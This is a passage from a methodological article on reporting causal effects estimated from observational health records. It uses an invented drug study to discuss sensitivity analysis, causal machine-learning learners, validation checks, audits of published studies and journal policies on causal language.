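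For the severe patients in the drug study, a complete statement might read: "We assumed that doctors ignored frailty when deciding whom to treat. A chart audit suggested that 40% of untreated and 20% of treated patients were frail, and earlier studies suggest that frail patients die two to three times as often. We fixed this range before we obtained the death records. Adjusting for frailty over this range raises the risk ratio from 0.75 to between 0.88 and 0.96. The ratio would reach 1 if frail patients died 3.5 times as often. Its upper confidence limit would reach 1 if they died 2.3 times as often, which is within our range. Severity, our strongest measured confounder, raises the risk of death eightfold. We consider the benefit probable but not established."

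A discussion that names a missing variable takes about a hundred words and is more useful than reporting an E-value of 2.0 and calling the result "robust". Authors who can't name one can reasonably fall back on an E-value or a marginal sensitivity model with good benchmarks.

### Draft item on sensitivity analysis

For each main causal effect, report:

1. the assumption that the analysis relaxes, the variables most likely to violate it, and the expected direction of the bias;
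2. the method and its parameters, described in terms that a specialist in the disease can judge;
3. the range of values examined, the evidence for that range, and whether the authors fixed it before seeing the results;
4. the estimate and its confidence interval across the range;
5. the strength of the most important measured confounders on the same scale;
6. the values at which the estimate and the confidence interval stop supporting the conclusion, and whether they fall within the range;
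7. for effects that vary between people, an interval for each reported group and the share of people whose recommended treatment could change;
8. any negative controls, with the reason for choosing them and all of their results;
9. the biases that none of these analyses covers, or, if the authors did no such analysis, the reason.

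## Reporting the machine learning

Readers can check the drug study's effect estimates by hand because severity and kidney function divide the patients into only three groups. With hundreds of variables, the analyst needs algorithms, and choices about those algorithms can change the size or even the direction of an estimate. The drug study is small enough to show what several of these choices do.

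### From patient records to an effect

An analysis with causal machine learning usually has three steps:

1. Fit the nuisance models. One predicts the probability of treatment from a patient's characteristics x, which is the propensity score e(x). Others predict the outcome, for example μ₁(x) with the drug and μ₀(x) without it.
2. Apply these models to patients whose records the analyst did not use to fit them.
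3. Combine the predictions with those patients' recorded treatments and outcomes, and fit an effect model that estimates the CATE, the average effect among people with the same characteristics.

For severe patients, good nuisance models would return e = 0.8, μ₁ = 0.30 and μ₀ = 0.40. The DR-learner (DR stands for "doubly robust") then calculates one number for each patient. Kennedy (2020), in *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, gives the formula:

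φ = (A − e(x)) ÷ [e(x) × (1 − e(x))] × (Y − μₐ(x)) + μ₁(x) − μ₀(x)

Here μₐ(x) is the predicted risk under the treatment that the patient actually got. The last two terms are the predicted effect, −0.10 for severe patients. The rest is a correction for how far the prediction missed this patient's outcome, and it counts more when the patient's treatment was an unlikely one. For two severe patients who survived, the results are:

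- took the drug: 0.2 ÷ 0.16 × (0 − 0.30) − 0.10 = −0.475
- did not take it: −0.8 ÷ 0.16 × (0 − 0.40) − 0.10 = +1.90

Statisticians call these numbers pseudo-outcomes. They are meaningful only when averaged, and neither is the drug's effect on that patient. The untreated survivor's effect, for example, is 0 if they would also have survived on the drug and +1 if the drug would have killed them, so it cannot be +1.90.

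| Severe patients | Number | Pseudo-outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug, died | 960 | +0.775 | +744 |
| Took the drug, survived | 2,240 | −0.475 | −1,064 |
| Did not take it, died | 320 | −3.10 | −992 |
| Did not take it, survived | 480 | +1.90 | +912 |
| All | 4,000 | −0.10 on average | −400 |

The effect model is a regression of the pseudo-outcomes on the patients' characteristics. Its estimate for severe patients is the average, −10 percentage points.

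"Doubly robust" means that the average is right if either the propensity score or the outcome predictions are right. If the outcome models wrongly predict a 50% risk for everyone but the propensity score is right, the average is still −10 points. It is also −10 if the outcome models are right and the propensity model wrongly gives every patient a 50% chance of treatment. With both mistakes, it is −28. In a trial, the analyst knows the propensity score. *Do machine learning methods lead to similar individualized treatment rules?* (2023), for example, used trial data in which half the patients got each treatment, and set the score to ½. Analysts of hospital records have to estimate both parts, and neither part corrects for a confounder that nobody recorded.

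### Why the analyst splits the patients

A flexible enough algorithm can memorise the records it trains on, predicting a risk of 0 for each survivor and 1 for each patient who died. The difference Y − μₐ(x) is then zero for everyone, so the correction in the formula is also zero and the estimate depends entirely on two overfitted models.

Kennedy's version prevents this by dividing the patients at random into three parts. The analyst fits the propensity model on one part and the outcome models on another, then calculates the pseudo-outcomes and fits the effect model on the third. The analyst can then swap the parts' roles and average the three results. This is called cross-fitting, and it lets every patient contribute to the effect estimate.

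The division depends on a random seed, a number that starts the computer's random number generator. If the drug study's analyst used a single split without swapping, the estimate for severe patients would vary from seed to seed with a standard deviation of nearly 3 points. Two people with the same data and code could easily publish estimates of −7 and −13. Cross-fitting removes most of this variation, though *Meta-Learners for Estimation of Causal Effects* (2022) notes that its importance for the DR-learner in limited samples is theoretically unclear. An analyst could also try twenty seeds and keep the most striking result, and readers could not tell.

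### Which choices change the answer

The DR-learner is one of several meta-learners, methods that estimate a CATE by solving ordinary prediction tasks with any algorithm. *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (2017) described three early ones, including the two simplest.

The S-learner fits a single model of the outcome, with treatment as one of the inputs. The analyst predicts each patient's risk with and without the drug and subtracts. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) points out that the fitted model can leave out the treatment. In the drug study, a decision tree with only one split would split on severity, which predicts death best. Each patient's predicted risk would then be the same with and without the drug, so the estimated effect would be zero.

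The T-learner fits two models, one to the treated patients and one to the untreated. Regularisation can distort its estimates. This common practice pulls predictions towards an average so that a model doesn't fit noise. Suppose each model moves its predictions a tenth of the way towards the overall death rate in its own group, which is 22.9% for treated patients and 10.0% for untreated ones. The estimated effect changes from −10 to −7.7 percentage points in severe cases and from −1 to +0.4 in mild ones, so the drug now seems to harm patients with mild disease. Severity is confounding the estimates again, because the two groups contain different shares of severe patients.

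| Method | Severe (points) | Mild (points) |
|---|---|---|
| S-learner, tree with one split | 0 | 0 |
| S-learner, linear regression without interactions | −4.6 | −4.6 |
| T-learner, exact death rates | −10 | −1 |
| T-learner, predictions pulled in by a tenth | −7.7 | +0.4 |
| DR-learner, same pulled-in predictions, correct propensity score | −10 | −1 |

Kennedy shows a similar failure in a simulation where the treatment has no effect. The outcome follows the same jagged curve with and without treatment. Most patients on one side of the curve are treated, and most on the other side are not. Fitting a separate curve to each group and subtracting one from the other produces a complicated effect that doesn't exist. Across 500 simulated datasets, the squared bias of the doubly robust estimates was about 100 times smaller than that of the subtraction method.

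The R-learner works with residuals, meaning what is left after subtracting a prediction. With m(x) as the predicted risk whatever the treatment, the analyst looks for the effect function τ(x) that minimises

Σ [(Y − m(x)) − (A − e(x)) × τ(x)]²

The R-learner also gives −10 and −1 in the drug study if the nuisance models are right. It differs from the DR-learner when the effect model is too simple to separate the groups. In the version of the study where doctors treated 95% of severe patients, if the analyst allows only one effect for everybody, the DR-learner would return the ATE, −4.6, and the R-learner would return the effect in the overlap population, −2.5. An author who states the estimand but not the learner may therefore have estimated something other than the stated estimand.

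Many medical researchers use the causal forest. Rehill (2024), in *How Do Applied Researchers Use the Causal Forest?*, explains the standard version as an R-learner built from decision trees. Two random forests predict treatment and outcome, and the analyst takes the residuals. A third forest uses these residuals to split the patients wherever the treatment effect seems to differ most. Each tree is "honest", meaning it uses about half of its patients to choose the splits and the other half to estimate the effects. To estimate the effect for a new patient, the software weights other patients by how often they land in the same final branch as the new patient.

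Several of these methods have performed well in simulations. Tjandra and colleagues prefer those that model the effect directly, such as the R- and DR-learners, when the nuisance models may be inaccurate. A guideline shouldn't prescribe a learner, because the best one depends on the data. It can require authors to name the learner they used and to report results from at least one other that works differently.

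### What authors need to disclose

Most of what a reader needs fits in a table. The entries on the right are invented.

| What to disclose | Why it can change the answer | The drug study |
|---|---|---|
| Variables in each model, and when someone recorded them | Adjusting for the day-14 marker made a helpful drug look harmful | "The nuisance models used severity, kidney function and 310 diagnosis codes, all recorded before the day of diagnosis. The effect model used only severity and kidney function." |
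| Algorithms, software and tuning | Pulling in predictions by a tenth reversed the effect in mild disease | "We used random forests with 4,000 trees and chose the minimum branch size by cross-validation." |
| Splitting | Without it, a model can memorise outcomes | "Three-way cross-fitting, with all records of one patient in the same part." |
| Seeds | One split moves the estimate by several points | "We report the median over 50 seeds. Estimates for severe patients ran from −9.1 to −10.8." |

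Some variables belong in neither kind of model. Tjandra and colleagues give the example of dose strength. An algorithm will use it because it predicts outcomes, but it is part of the treatment, so adjusting for it can hide the treatment's effect. Gutman and colleagues warn against variables that affect the choice of treatment but have no other link to the outcome, because they can increase both bias and variance.

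This is also why authors should not aim for the most accurate propensity model. In ordinary prediction, analysts want a high AUROC, which here is the probability that a random treated patient has a higher score than a random untreated one. Severity alone gives 0.79 in the drug study. An AUROC of 1 would mean that the two groups' scores did not overlap, so positivity failed and no comparison was possible. A value near 0.5 may mean good overlap or a poor model, so AUROC alone is not enough to judge overlap. Gutman and colleagues recommend plotting the scores for treated and untreated patients together and showing clinicians which variables drive them.

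It is also useful to report the effective sample size, which measures how much information is left after weighting. It is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the original drug study, weighting the 5,600 untreated patients to represent the whole population gives an effective sample size of 3,636. When doctors treat 95% of severe patients, there are 5,000 untreated patients but the effective sample size is only 1,143, because each of the 200 severe ones counts twenty times. Authors who report effects for subgroups should give the effective sample size for each subgroup.

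Analyses often exclude patients with extreme scores. Gutman and colleagues, who want to build systems that recommend treatments, prefer to "defer" on these patients, meaning the system makes no recommendation and the doctor decides. They suggest describing these patients with simple tables or a single small decision tree, then asking clinicians whether they always treat such patients the same way. If the clinicians disagree, something is probably wrong with the data or the model. Gutman and colleagues also suggest checking whether vulnerable groups have unusually extreme scores, which may point to bias in existing care.

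Finally, authors have to say which kinds of uncertainty their intervals include. Gutman and colleagues distinguish statistical uncertainty from causal uncertainty, which concerns assumptions such as exchangeability. Most software reports only statistical uncertainty, and not always accurately. Moolla's *Neutral Comparison Study of Causal Machine Learning Methods* simulated data for cost-effectiveness studies and tested a forest method widely used in them. The method's 95% intervals contained the true effect only 63% to 89% of the time.

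### Why there is no test set

Developers of a prediction model can set aside some patients and compare predicted deaths with actual ones. Researchers cannot check an estimated treatment effect this way, because each record shows only one of the patient's two potential outcomes. Setting aside more patients does not solve this problem.

Authors can still test the nuisance models on new patients, but good results there are weak evidence about the effects. The one-split tree, which ignores the drug, predicts deaths with a mean squared error of 0.1145. A model that has the exact death rate for every combination of severity and treatment does only slightly better, at 0.1138, even though the tree estimates an effect of zero for every patient. Gutman and colleagues therefore use such tests only to discard the worst models.

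Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Relative Error-Based Evaluation Framework of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators*, build on a way to compare two effect models without knowing the truth. If τ̂₁ and τ̂₂ are the two models' estimates and τ is the true CATE, the difference between their mean squared errors is the average of

τ̂₁² − τ̂₂² − 2 × (τ̂₁ − τ̂₂) × τ

Subtracting one model's squared error from the other's cancels the square of the true effect τ, which is the same for both. The difference still depends on τ itself, which an analyst can replace with pseudo-outcomes, since they average to τ if the assumptions hold. The difference shows which model is closer to the truth but not whether either is close, and an unmeasured confounder would distort it too.

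### Benchmarks with known answers

If a researcher simulates the patients, the true effects are known. The usual error measure is the precision in estimation of heterogeneous effects (PEHE):

PEHE = √(average of (estimated effect − true effect)²)

Some authors leave out the square root in PEHE. In the drug study, a model that predicted an effect of −4.6 points for every patient would be off by 5.4 points for severe patients and 3.6 for mild ones. Its PEHE would be 4.4 points, nearly as large as the average effect.

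Simulations can show how many patients a method needs. Moolla measured each patient's benefit in money, and the forest's average PEHE fell from £16,395 with 500 simulated patients to £4,332 with 100,000. Its decisions about which treatment was worth its cost were reliably better than chance only with 10,000 or more patients, so a hospital registry of 2,000 may be too small for such decisions.

Benchmarks are worse at showing which method is best. In *CausalProfiler*, Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers rely on a handful of datasets whose built-in assumptions may favour one method, and they cite earlier work in which minor changes to the simulation greatly altered the ranking of methods. Their software instead generates many random datasets within limits that the researcher states. Even so, benchmark results are weak evidence of how a method will perform on a particular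 hospital's records. Gutman and colleagues suggest a more relevant test, which keeps the real patients and their treatments and simulates only the outcomes. An author can then report whether the method would have found a realistic effect in this dataset, had there been one.

### Checks on real patients

To check calibration, the analyst sorts patients not used to fit the model by their predicted effect, divides them into groups, and estimates the average effect in each group, for example from pseudo-outcomes. If the model predicts −16 for a group whose average effect is estimated at −6, it overstates the effect. With observational data, agreement between the predictions and the estimates doesn't rule out confounding. If doctors kept the drug from frail patients, both are biased in the same direction and may agree perfectly.

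**Ranking.** A ranking test checks whether the patients with the largest predicted benefit do benefit most. In the drug example, the top 30% should be the 3,000 severe patients whose kidneys work, and their average effect is −16, compared with −4.6 overall. If the predicted differences were noise, the top group would also average about −4.6. A model that doubled every effect would pass this test but fail a calibration test, so authors need both tests.

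**Null and negative-control treatments.** The analyst reruns the whole analysis after replacing the real treatment with either a random one or one that experts know has no effect. The random treatment can't reveal a missing confounder. If a study reports different effects for different patients, those differences should disappear in the rerun along with the overall effect. Rehill argues that authors need to check assumptions at the level at which they interpret the results, so a study that divides patients into fifths by predicted effect should run the test in each fifth.

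Tjandra and colleagues treat stable results across different learners as support, and Gutman and colleagues treat low correlation between those results as a warning. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement because every learner is missing the same confounders.

**Comparison with a trial.** An author can compare the average of the predicted effects with the result of a trial of the same drug, but a match doesn't validate the predictions for different kinds of patient. The predicted effects in the drug study average −4.6. A model that got the pattern backwards, predicting −1 for severe patients and −7 for mild ones, would have the same average.

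The strictest check is to test the predictions on randomised patients. Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects*, did this with two stroke trials of aspirin, one with 19,435 patients and the other with 21,106. They trained 17 methods, including S-, T-, X- and DR-learners and causal forests, on two thirds of the patients and tested them on the rest. They repeated this over as many as 1,000 random splits, and also trained on one trial and tested on the other. In the training data, patients whom the models predicted aspirin would harm did worse on aspirin, but this pattern disappeared in the test data. None of the 17 methods validated reliably, including the more complex ones, which had separated the patients more sharply in training.

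Confounding can't explain this, because aspirin was assigned at random. One explanation is that aspirin helps most stroke patients about equally, so there was little variation to find. That would be reassuring about aspirin but not about the methods, which estimated variation anyway. An author without a test set would have published those estimates.

Chen and colleagues also judged the models partly by whether their scores came close to 1, which is too demanding. One score, the c-for-benefit, is computed by matching treated with untreated patients who have similar predicted benefits, then checking how often the pairs with a larger predicted benefit also have the better observed result. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Even a model with the exact effects for the invented drug would score only about 0.59 when comparing severe pairs with mild ones, because whether a single patient dies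 is mostly luck. The gap between training and test results is stronger evidence.

### What audits found

The broadest recent audit is *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects With Real-World Health Data*, by Möller, Wild and colleagues, published in *Value in Health* in 2026. From 1,743 records, they selected 74 studies, published between 2014 and 2025, that used machine learning on real-world data to estimate how treatment effects vary. Eight studies used only prediction models, which are unsuited to the task, nine modelled the outcomes and compared them, and 58 used methods designed for conditional average treatment effects (CATEs). These counts add up to 75, presumably because one study used two approaches. Möller and colleagues found that the quality of the methods was inconsistent, and they call for better evaluation standards and more transparent reporting.

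In a conference abstract from the same year, *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Pharmacoepidemiologic Studies*, Wang, Li and colleagues found 35 drug studies that used causal forests, 17 of which used insurance claims or health records. Thirteen of the 35 (37%) did not evaluate the model's performance, and six (17%) checked calibration.

Older audits give more detail on what papers leave out. Rehill reviewed 133 papers from all fields that used the causal forest up to April 2024, and 72 of them relied on measured confounders. Only 23 of the 133 reported any check of overlap, so at least 49 of the 72, which most needed the check, didn't report one. Eighteen papers ran a placebo-type test, mostly on the average effect. Fifty-four did not name their software, and 69 did not give the number of trees. Papers that gave the number used between 300 and 100,000.

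Some of these omissions matter more than others. Adding trees takes more computing time but doesn't cause overfitting, so a missing tree count is a small fault. A missing overlap check is more serious because it could hide that the data contain no untreated severe patients. Rehill also found that 33 papers showed a histogram of individual estimates, which looks like evidence that the effect varies but can't be distinguished from noise around a constant effect. Some studies gained nothing by setting aside a separate estimation sample, since a causal forest already predicts each patient's effect from trees that did not use that patient.

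*Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* (Smit, Krijthe and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 79 studies of treatments that change over time. About 39% used reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns a sequence of treatment decisions, and the rest used statistical methods for time-varying confounding. Only seven studies (9%) mentioned all three of exchangeability, positivity and consistency, and 54 (68%) didn't mention positivity. The studies that used reinforcement learning generally did worse. Eleven of the 20 studies that checked positivity never used the word, which is a good reason for a checklist to require the check rather than the term. Smit and colleagues hoped that PRECOG, still unfinished, would help.

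### The PATH statement's caution

The PATH statement on varying treatment effects in trials distinguishes two approaches. A risk model predicts each patient's risk of the outcome, and the analyst compares the treatment's effect at different levels of risk. An effect model includes interactions between the treatment and patients' characteristics to estimate directly how the effect varies. PATH is more cautious about effect models, because analysts have many interactions to choose from and can easily fit noise.

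Supporters of causal machine learning reasonably reply that a risk model can't separate two patients who have the same risk but respond differently. If the drug harmed carriers of a gene variant that made no difference to untreated patients, a risk model would mix carriers with everyone else. Honest trees, sample splitting and cross-fitting are also meant to prevent the overfitting that PATH warns about. Feuerriegel and colleagues recommend simple models for small samples, but add that these models can be wrong too, because they assume a form for the relationship that nobody has checked.

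The stroke results support PATH. The methods that failed included both honest forests and logistic regressions, even though the data had no confounding and more patients than most hospital studies. This supports caution about effect models in general more than about flexible ones in particular. Authors would do well to report the effect by level of predicted risk alongside any finer breakdown, so that readers can see whether the finer one adds anything that holds up in testing.

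### Hypotheses or treatment advice?

Tjandra and colleagues would treat results from observational data only as hypotheses. Gutman and colleagues go further and want to improve on current practice by recommending treatments where doctors have no clear guidelines and already treat similar patients differently. Their results in patients with heart failure who developed kidney injury in hospital suggest that their method could do better than current care.

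In the drug study, 1,568 of the 10,000 patients died under their doctors' actual choices. If the estimates are right, giving the drug to everyone except severe patients with failing kidneys would reduce this to 1,360. A more careful system would recommend the drug only to severe patients with working kidneys, the one group for whom the recommendation would hold under moderate hidden confounding, and leave the other 7,000 patients to their doctors. Deaths would then fall only to 1,472, so deferring to doctors gives up more than half of the 208 deaths avoided in return for protection against error.

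The disagreement is about whether anyone can know without a trial that a system beats current practice. The figures above come from the same records as the recommendations, so they depend on the same unverifiable assumption about doctors' choices. Deferral and sensitivity analysis reduce that dependence but don't remove it. But doctors without guidelines also act on unverified beliefs, and waiting for a trial of every decision would leave many patients with nothing better. Tjandra and colleagues have the better default for a published article, though Gutman and colleagues' approach suggests which trial to run. Researchers can randomise whether doctors see the system's recommendations, and count deaths. That trial tests whether using the system helps, without needing the estimated effect for each patient to be right.

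### Wording for a machine learning item

For each causal effect estimated with machine learning, report:

1. the learner, the algorithm for each model, and the software and its version;
2. the variables available to each model, and the latest time at which anyone recorded them;
3. how the authors tuned the models, including any defaults they kept and any changes they made after seeing the effects;
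4. how they divided patients between fitting and estimation, how many random seeds they used, and how far the results varied between them;
5. the propensity scores of treated and untreated patients and the effective sample size, overall and in each subgroup with its own estimate;
6. the number and characteristics of patients whom they excluded or for whom they made no recommendation, with the rule they applied;
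7. an interval for each reported effect, and whether it allows only for chance or also for hidden confounding;
8. calibration and ranking of the predicted effects in patients not used for fitting, any null or negative-control tests at the same level of detail, and the estimates from at least one other learner, or a statement that they did none of these;
9. whether they offer the result as a hypothesis or as a basis for treating patients, and, if as a basis for treatment, the evidence from randomised patients that supports this use.

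## Separating causal claims from associational ones

Many readers of the drug study will see only its abstract, not the details on learners, overlap and hidden confounding. If the author writes there only that the drug "was associated with" lower mortality, those readers can't tell whether the author estimated an effect or noticed a pattern in the records. The checklist therefore needs a separate item on the wording of claims.

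### One set of records, three kinds of claim

Researchers can use hospital records to answer three kinds of question. A descriptive question is about what happened to the patients in those records, a predictive question is about what will probably happen to similar patients, and a causal question is about what would happen if doctors treated them differently.

| Kind | A sentence for the drug study | What would make it wrong |
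|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Of the 4,400 patients who took the drug, 22.9% died, compared with 10.0% of the 5,600 who did not." | Errors in the records |
| Predictive | "Knowing only whether a new patient gets the drug, we would forecast a 22.9% risk of death for those who do and 10.0% for those who don't." | Errors in the records, or new patients and prescribing habits that differ from the old ones |
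| Causal | "If prescribing depended only on severity, 14.4% of patients would have died had all of them taken the drug, and 19.0% had none of them taken it." | Errors in the records, vague treatments, or severity groups that doctors always or never treated |

All three sentences can be true at once, because doctors give the drug mostly to patients who are already likely to die.

### What "linked to" lets an author do

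Suppose an author writes, "The drug was linked to higher mortality, and doctors should consider this when prescribing." Following this advice would mean prescribing the drug less, which makes sense only if the drug causes deaths. But if a critic points out that severity of illness explains the difference, the author can answer that "linked" never meant "caused".

The title of *Hedges, mottes, and baileys* refers to the practice of implying a causal claim and retreating to an associational one when challenged. The bailey of a medieval castle was its open courtyard, and the motte was the fortified mound people retreated to under attack. In the experiments, participants judged abstracts worded in either plain causal language or ambiguous statistical language. They rated the design and analysis more highly when the wording was ambiguous, which suggests that vague wording made the research look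 more careful. They also thought that policy recommendations were at least as well supported, although such recommendations make sense only if there is a causal effect.

"Predictor" is also easy to misread. To a statistician, "the drug was an independent predictor of death" means that the drug improves a model's forecasts even when the model includes the other variables. Many readers will take "independent" to mean that the drug kills people by itself. "Risk factor" is vaguer, and 59 of the 66 articles reviewed in *Covariate selection strategies and estimands* used it. Some authors meant a known cause, such as sugary snacks in a study of tooth decay, and others meant something doctors should try to change.

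Readers can sometimes tell from the analysis whether a study has a causal aim. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, a 2026 primer on gum disease research, argues that investigators who wanted only an association could compute a correlation and stop, so those who adjust for confounders are looking for an effect. This is slightly too strong, because statisticians also adjust death rates for age when they compare countries, without making causal claims. But the argument does apply to authors who call their adjustment variables "confounders", since that word refers to causes.

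### Should only trials use causal words?

Many journals allow causal wording only for randomised trials. In *The Use of Cause-and-Effect Language in the JAMA Network Journals*, a post on AMA Style Insider, the blog of the American Medical Association's style manual, a manuscript editor explains the policy. The verb "effect" means to bring about a change, and trials are among the few studies designed to show that a treatment did so. The editor describes constantly removing causal wording from observational papers.

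*Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* (August 2026) recommends replacing "X increases the risk of Y" with a statement that X was associated with a higher prevalence of Y within the specified model. It advises this because the causal wording implies that changing X would change Y, which an exploratory model can't establish. This is good advice for exploratory models, which screen many variables at once. The other variables aren't chosen as adjustments for any particular one, so one coefficient may be close to a causal effect while another is mostly bias.

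Miguel Hernán, co-author of the textbook that supplied the aspirin example, argued in 2018, however, that banning the word "causal" damages studies designed around a single treatment. His example is whether a daily glass of wine changes the ten-year risk of heart disease, which no long-term trial has tested. Wine drinkers and abstainers differ in many ways, but the association between wine and heart disease exists with or without adjustment, so an analyst has a reason to adjust for differences such as smoking only when the goal is to estimate the effect of wine. Hernán therefore wants authors to say that they are trying to estimate a causal effect and to express their doubt by discussing their assumptions. He accepts that observational studies can't definitively prove causation, but he thinks authors can name a goal without claiming to have reached it.

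Supporters of the ban can reply that readers remember claims and forget assumptions, so a newspaper may well print "the drug lowers mortality" without the sentence about severity. That worry is fair, but "associated" doesn't seem to protect readers either. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* notes that when researchers with causal aims avoid causal words, clinical guideline writers have to decide whether stronger wording is justified. They are usually less able to judge this than the researchers, who know the data.

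Too much caution can also do harm. *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies* argues that the harms of a false claim and a missed effect need to be weighed in context. If the drug study's assumptions hold, giving the drug to the 5,600 untreated patients would prevent 128 deaths. Reporting only a "link" gives doctors little reason to consider doing so.

Hernán's side has the better argument for studies of one treatment, as long as authors do more than change the verb. *Hedges, mottes, and baileys* recommends his approach but strongly discourages simply replacing "predicts" with "causes" in a finished manuscript.

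### How 1,170 articles worded their findings

Haber, Wieten and colleagues (2022), in *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*, examined how abstracts describe the link between an exposure and an outcome. They took 65 non-randomised studies published between 2010 and 2019 from each of 18 prominent medical, public health and epidemiology journals. Each study had one main exposure and one main outcome. Two reviewers independently identified the sentence in the abstract that linked the two and rated how strongly it implied a cause. A third reviewer saw both ratings and made the final one. The reviewers also rated any recommendation to act, which 400 of the 1,170 abstracts contained.

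| Causal implication | Sentences stating the finding | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 5.3% |
| Weak | 34.2% | 19.0% |
| Moderate | 33.2% | 42.8% |
| Strong | 18.7% | 33.0% |

The main word linking exposure to outcome was a form of "associate" in 45.7% of abstracts and a form of "cause" in 0.8%. Even so, about half of the linking sentences moderately or strongly implied causality. In 44.5% of the abstracts with a recommendation, the recommendation implied more causality than the finding it was based on.

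The reviewers also rated words on their own, and 26 of the 47 thought that "associate" carried at least some causal meaning. Haber and colleagues suspect that researchers have used the word as a substitute for causal language for so long that many no longer believe it means only association. Its use doesn't distinguish observational studies from randomised trials either, since it was also the most common linking word in the 105 trials they examined for comparison.

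Of the 390 studies read in full (a third of the articles), 80.0% discussed how the exposure might cause the outcome and 68.7% mentioned confounding, but only 3.8% presented a formal causal model. About a quarter included a disclaimer about causation.

The reviewers often disagreed, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The two independent reviewers gave the same rating to 35.1% of the sentences, compared with about 28% expected if both had chosen at random in the proportions shown in the table. Most of the other pairs of ratings differed by one step. Many reviewers probably volunteered because they were interested in causal inference, and they may notice implied causes that a busy clinician would miss. The reviewers did not judge whether any claim was justified.

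Journal editors can't enforce a list of causal words when trained reviewers disagree about what the words imply. "Lower", for example, is descriptive in "people who took the drug had lower mortality" and causal in "the drug lowered mortality".

Wording can also shift within a single paper. *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies* examined 60 papers published in *The BMJ* in 2018 and found that about a fifth used causal language inconsistently.

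### JAMA's proposal and the current rules

JAMA's instructions to authors used to state that causal language "should be used only for randomized clinical trials", though the editors had made rare exceptions. *Causal Inference About the Effects of Interventions From Observational Studies* (Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo, 2024) proposed replacing this rule. It was published in JAMA and written by one of the journal's statistical editors and its editor in chief.

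Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo object that this rule makes the wording depend on a single feature of the design. Nobody should draw causal conclusions from a simple comparison of the groups in a trial that lost many of its patients, but the rule gives such problems less weight than a lack of randomisation. The rule also protects weak observational studies from criticism. If the author of the drug study claims only an association, a reviewer who raises frailty is objecting to a claim the author never made. They suggest six questions instead:

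1. What is the causal question?
2. What quantity would answer it, if known?
3. What is the study design?
4. What causal assumptions do the authors make?
5. How can the data answer the question, in principle and in practice?
6. Is a causal interpretation tenable?

The drug study could use causal words in its introduction to state the question and in its methods to explain the assumptions. Whether the results support a causal interpretation would depend on the answer to the sixth question. Two editors could answer it differently, and Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo accept that it takes subjective judgement. This seems acceptable, since under the old rule readers have to make the same judgement with less information.

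JAMA published the proposal with a note from its editors, *What Does the Proposed Causal Inference Framework for Observational Studies Mean* (Flanagin, Lewis and colleagues, 2024). In *Is the JAMA opening up their language for causal effects?*, a researcher in causal inference and machine learning for healthcare called the proposal a great step towards a more balanced approach. JAMA has since published *Causal Language for Studies Using Difference-in-Differences Analyses*, about studies that compare how outcomes changed in places that adopted a policy and places that did not.

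Major journals still differ on when they allow causal language. In November 2025, *Covariate selection strategies and estimands* described *JAMA* as allowing it only for randomised trials, and *NEJM* as not allowing it in observational studies. *The BMJ* decides case by case, according to *Improving causal inference research in general medical journals*, an editorial by Feeney, Islam and Kurth (2026). Forty-seven editors representing 35 respiratory, sleep and critical care journals have issued guidance for observational studies with causal aims. *Watch your language*, a review of wording in veterinary research, reports that this guidance recommends causal diagrams and rejects choosing confounders by their P-values.

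The BMJ editorial accompanied a guide by Labrecque and Kezios, *How and when to use causal and associational language* (2026). They advise researchers with a causal question to report a causal estimate and its assumptions, rather than an association that doesn't answer the question. They also advise wording that distinguishes the estimand from the estimate. "We estimate that the drug lowers mortality by 4.6 points, assuming that prescribing depended only on severity" does this and is still plainly causal, whereas "The drug lowers mortality by 4.6 points" blurs the distinction.

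### Listing each claim with its assumptions

A paper usually makes several claims, and some need much more support than others. Authors can show this in a table that lists what each claim requires, how they tested it and what would refute it. For the drug study, with some invented checks, it might look like this:

| Claim | What it requires | How the author tested it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
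| More treated than untreated patients died | Accurate records of prescriptions and deaths | Compared 300 records with paper charts | Enough errors to reverse the difference |
| A prescription for the drug marks a patient at high risk | Future patients and prescribing like those in the records | Forecast deaths among the next year's patients | Treated patients in that year dying no more often than others |
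| The drug lowers the risk of death by 4.6 points on average | Exchangeability, positivity and consistency, given severity | Hip fractures as a negative control, patient counts by severity, refill dates | A large trial in similar patients that found no benefit |
| It helps severe patients with working kidneys most | The same, given severity and kidney function | Ranking test in patients not used for fitting | Equal benefit in all groups in a trial |
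| Severe patients with failing kidneys should not take it | The same, with almost no hidden confounding | Sensitivity analysis, in which harm becomes uncertain if a hidden factor shifts the odds of treatment 1.2-fold | A trial in these patients that found a benefit |

A doctor could act most directly on the last claim, but it has the weakest support. In an ordinary discussion section, the author could mention accurate forecasts and a passed negative control and let readers assume that they support the advice about kidneys. The table puts each test beside the claim it bears on, and an author who did no test for a claim has to write "none" in that cell.

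Dang and colleagues published a table of this kind for their study of an online game. They wanted to know whether players who fight other players on their first day are more likely to return the next day. Of those who fought, 89% returned, compared with 65% of the others. Adjustment reduced the difference from 24 percentage points to between 14 and 17. In the row on hidden confounding, they report an E-value of 1.66 and state that a hidden variable linked that strongly to both fighting and returning could explain the result away.

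Two other rows show problems with such a table. One lists no remaining confounding as an assumption and a test with a shuffled treatment as the evidence, but shuffling can't reveal a missing confounder. In the other, the claim that the effect is identifiable fails only if no valid adjustment set exists. An algorithm drew the causal graph and treated the number of earlier battles and sessions as consequences of fighting other players, although the game had recorded both beforehand. The main analysis therefore adjusted only for whether a player had connected a digital wallet. Dang and colleagues acknowledge the algorithm's error, but their condition for failure was never met because the faulty graph contained a valid adjustment set. The last column should therefore describe something that could turn out to be true of the patients or players, not only an output of the software.

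### When a feature's importance passes for its effect

In machine learning papers, authors most often slip from predictive to causal claims when they rank variables by "feature importance", a score for how much a model relies on each one. One common version shuffles a variable's values among patients and measures how much the model's error grows.

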